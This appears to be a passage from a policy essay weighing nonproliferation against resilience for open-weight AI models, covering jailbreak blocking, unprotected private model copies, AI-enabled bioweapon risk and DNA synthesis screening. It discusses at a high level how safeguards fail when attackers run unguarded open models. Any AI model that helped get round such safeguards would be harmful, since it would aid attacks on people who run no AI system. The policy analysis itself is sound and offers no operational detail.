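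The experience with fuzzers applies best to AI models that find software flaws, because the software's owner can run the same model as an attacker and has the source code. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programmes important but insufficient, and want to extend AI-assisted red-teaming to schools, hospitals and small businesses. The experience with fuzzers applies less well to organisations that can't act on what a model finds. A hospital benefits from a list of flaws only if somebody there, or at its suppliers, has time to fix them.

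A company that runs its own model can block published jailbreaks, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but nobody can make the owner of a private copy of an open-weight model block them.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

People who worry about AI misuse disagree about whether to limit access to dangerous capabilities or prepare for many people having them. The first approach is called nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons. The second is called resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it.

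Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are well known and open models are only months behind closed ones. Serious enforcement would require restricting open weights, licensing developers and perhaps limiting ordinary customers' access, and it could still fail if somebody found a cheaper way to train models. They also point out that the US government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually gave up, and that encryption went on to make online banking possible. But encryption is mainly a protective technology, so this is a weak precedent for a model that could help people build weapons.

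Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation. They take AI's potential to transform society seriously and expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences. They write that resilience, the most neglected of these, "must become central". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts much of the case for worrying about catastrophic misuse but thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

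The position's main weakness is that somebody has to build the resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments would have to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies, and they call the US record on this underwhelming. If the defences don't arrive, widespread access is more dangerous. A delay of a few months could still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so restrictions and resilience can support each other.

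Others think developers should withhold some capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer publishes weights if it has shown that this is safe and restricts them if there is a credible threat of misuse. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails, but the tests would achieve little if the developer could publish the weights anyway.

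Amodei gives biology as an example of a field where attackers may have a strong advantage. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. In terms of the worked example, defenders would be unable to lower the success rate in time.

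The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that open models will eventually prove too dangerous, but thinks that fighting for a ban now would use up political support and fail. He expects governments to act after the first serious incident. He argues that most bioterrorists have been incompetent (the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero), and that AI should make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and serve as a warning.

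Alexander acknowledges that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small one to happen in time. Even if one does, a government could then stop developers from publishing new models, but it couldn't retrieve the weights that people had already downloaded. Waiting therefore works only if the models released by then can't yet cause the disaster the government wants to prevent.

### When the victim runs no AI system

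A software exploit harms a system whose owner can usually patch it. But someone who misuses an AI model may harm people who don't run any AI system, and no guard model or retrained classifier protects them if the attacker runs an unprotected copy. The analogy with security is weakest here because the people who benefit from better safeguards may not be the people at risk.

Supporters of openness reply that defences can be outside the model. Someone who uses an AI model to find a software flaw still needs a computer with that flaw, and its owner can fix it. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker also has to obtain materials, get specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence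 and the customer before shipping, and this works the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

Such a check can restore the last of the four conditions from computer security, that the attacker must pass through the defended system, because an attacker who can avoid the model's developer may still have to go through a DNA supplier.

In the pandemic example, the new model made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. If there was no screening before, then to bring the risk back to its earlier level, screening would have to stop 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. This would be hard because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. AI may also make screening harder, since a check that only compares orders with known pathogens might not recognise a new one. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) cites recent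 work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons are demonstrably effective. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of prevention and has further chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them and responding.

Some harms have no good downstream defence. If someone uses an open model to make sexual images of a real child, platforms can remove copies, but the child has already been harmed.

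Downstream defences also don't show that open release benefits defenders. DNA screening would reduce the risk of an attack even if nobody ever published another model. Screening makes a release less dangerous, but if a government introduces it only after developers publish models that are capable in biology, attackers will have both the weights and an unscreened supply of DNA until the screening works.
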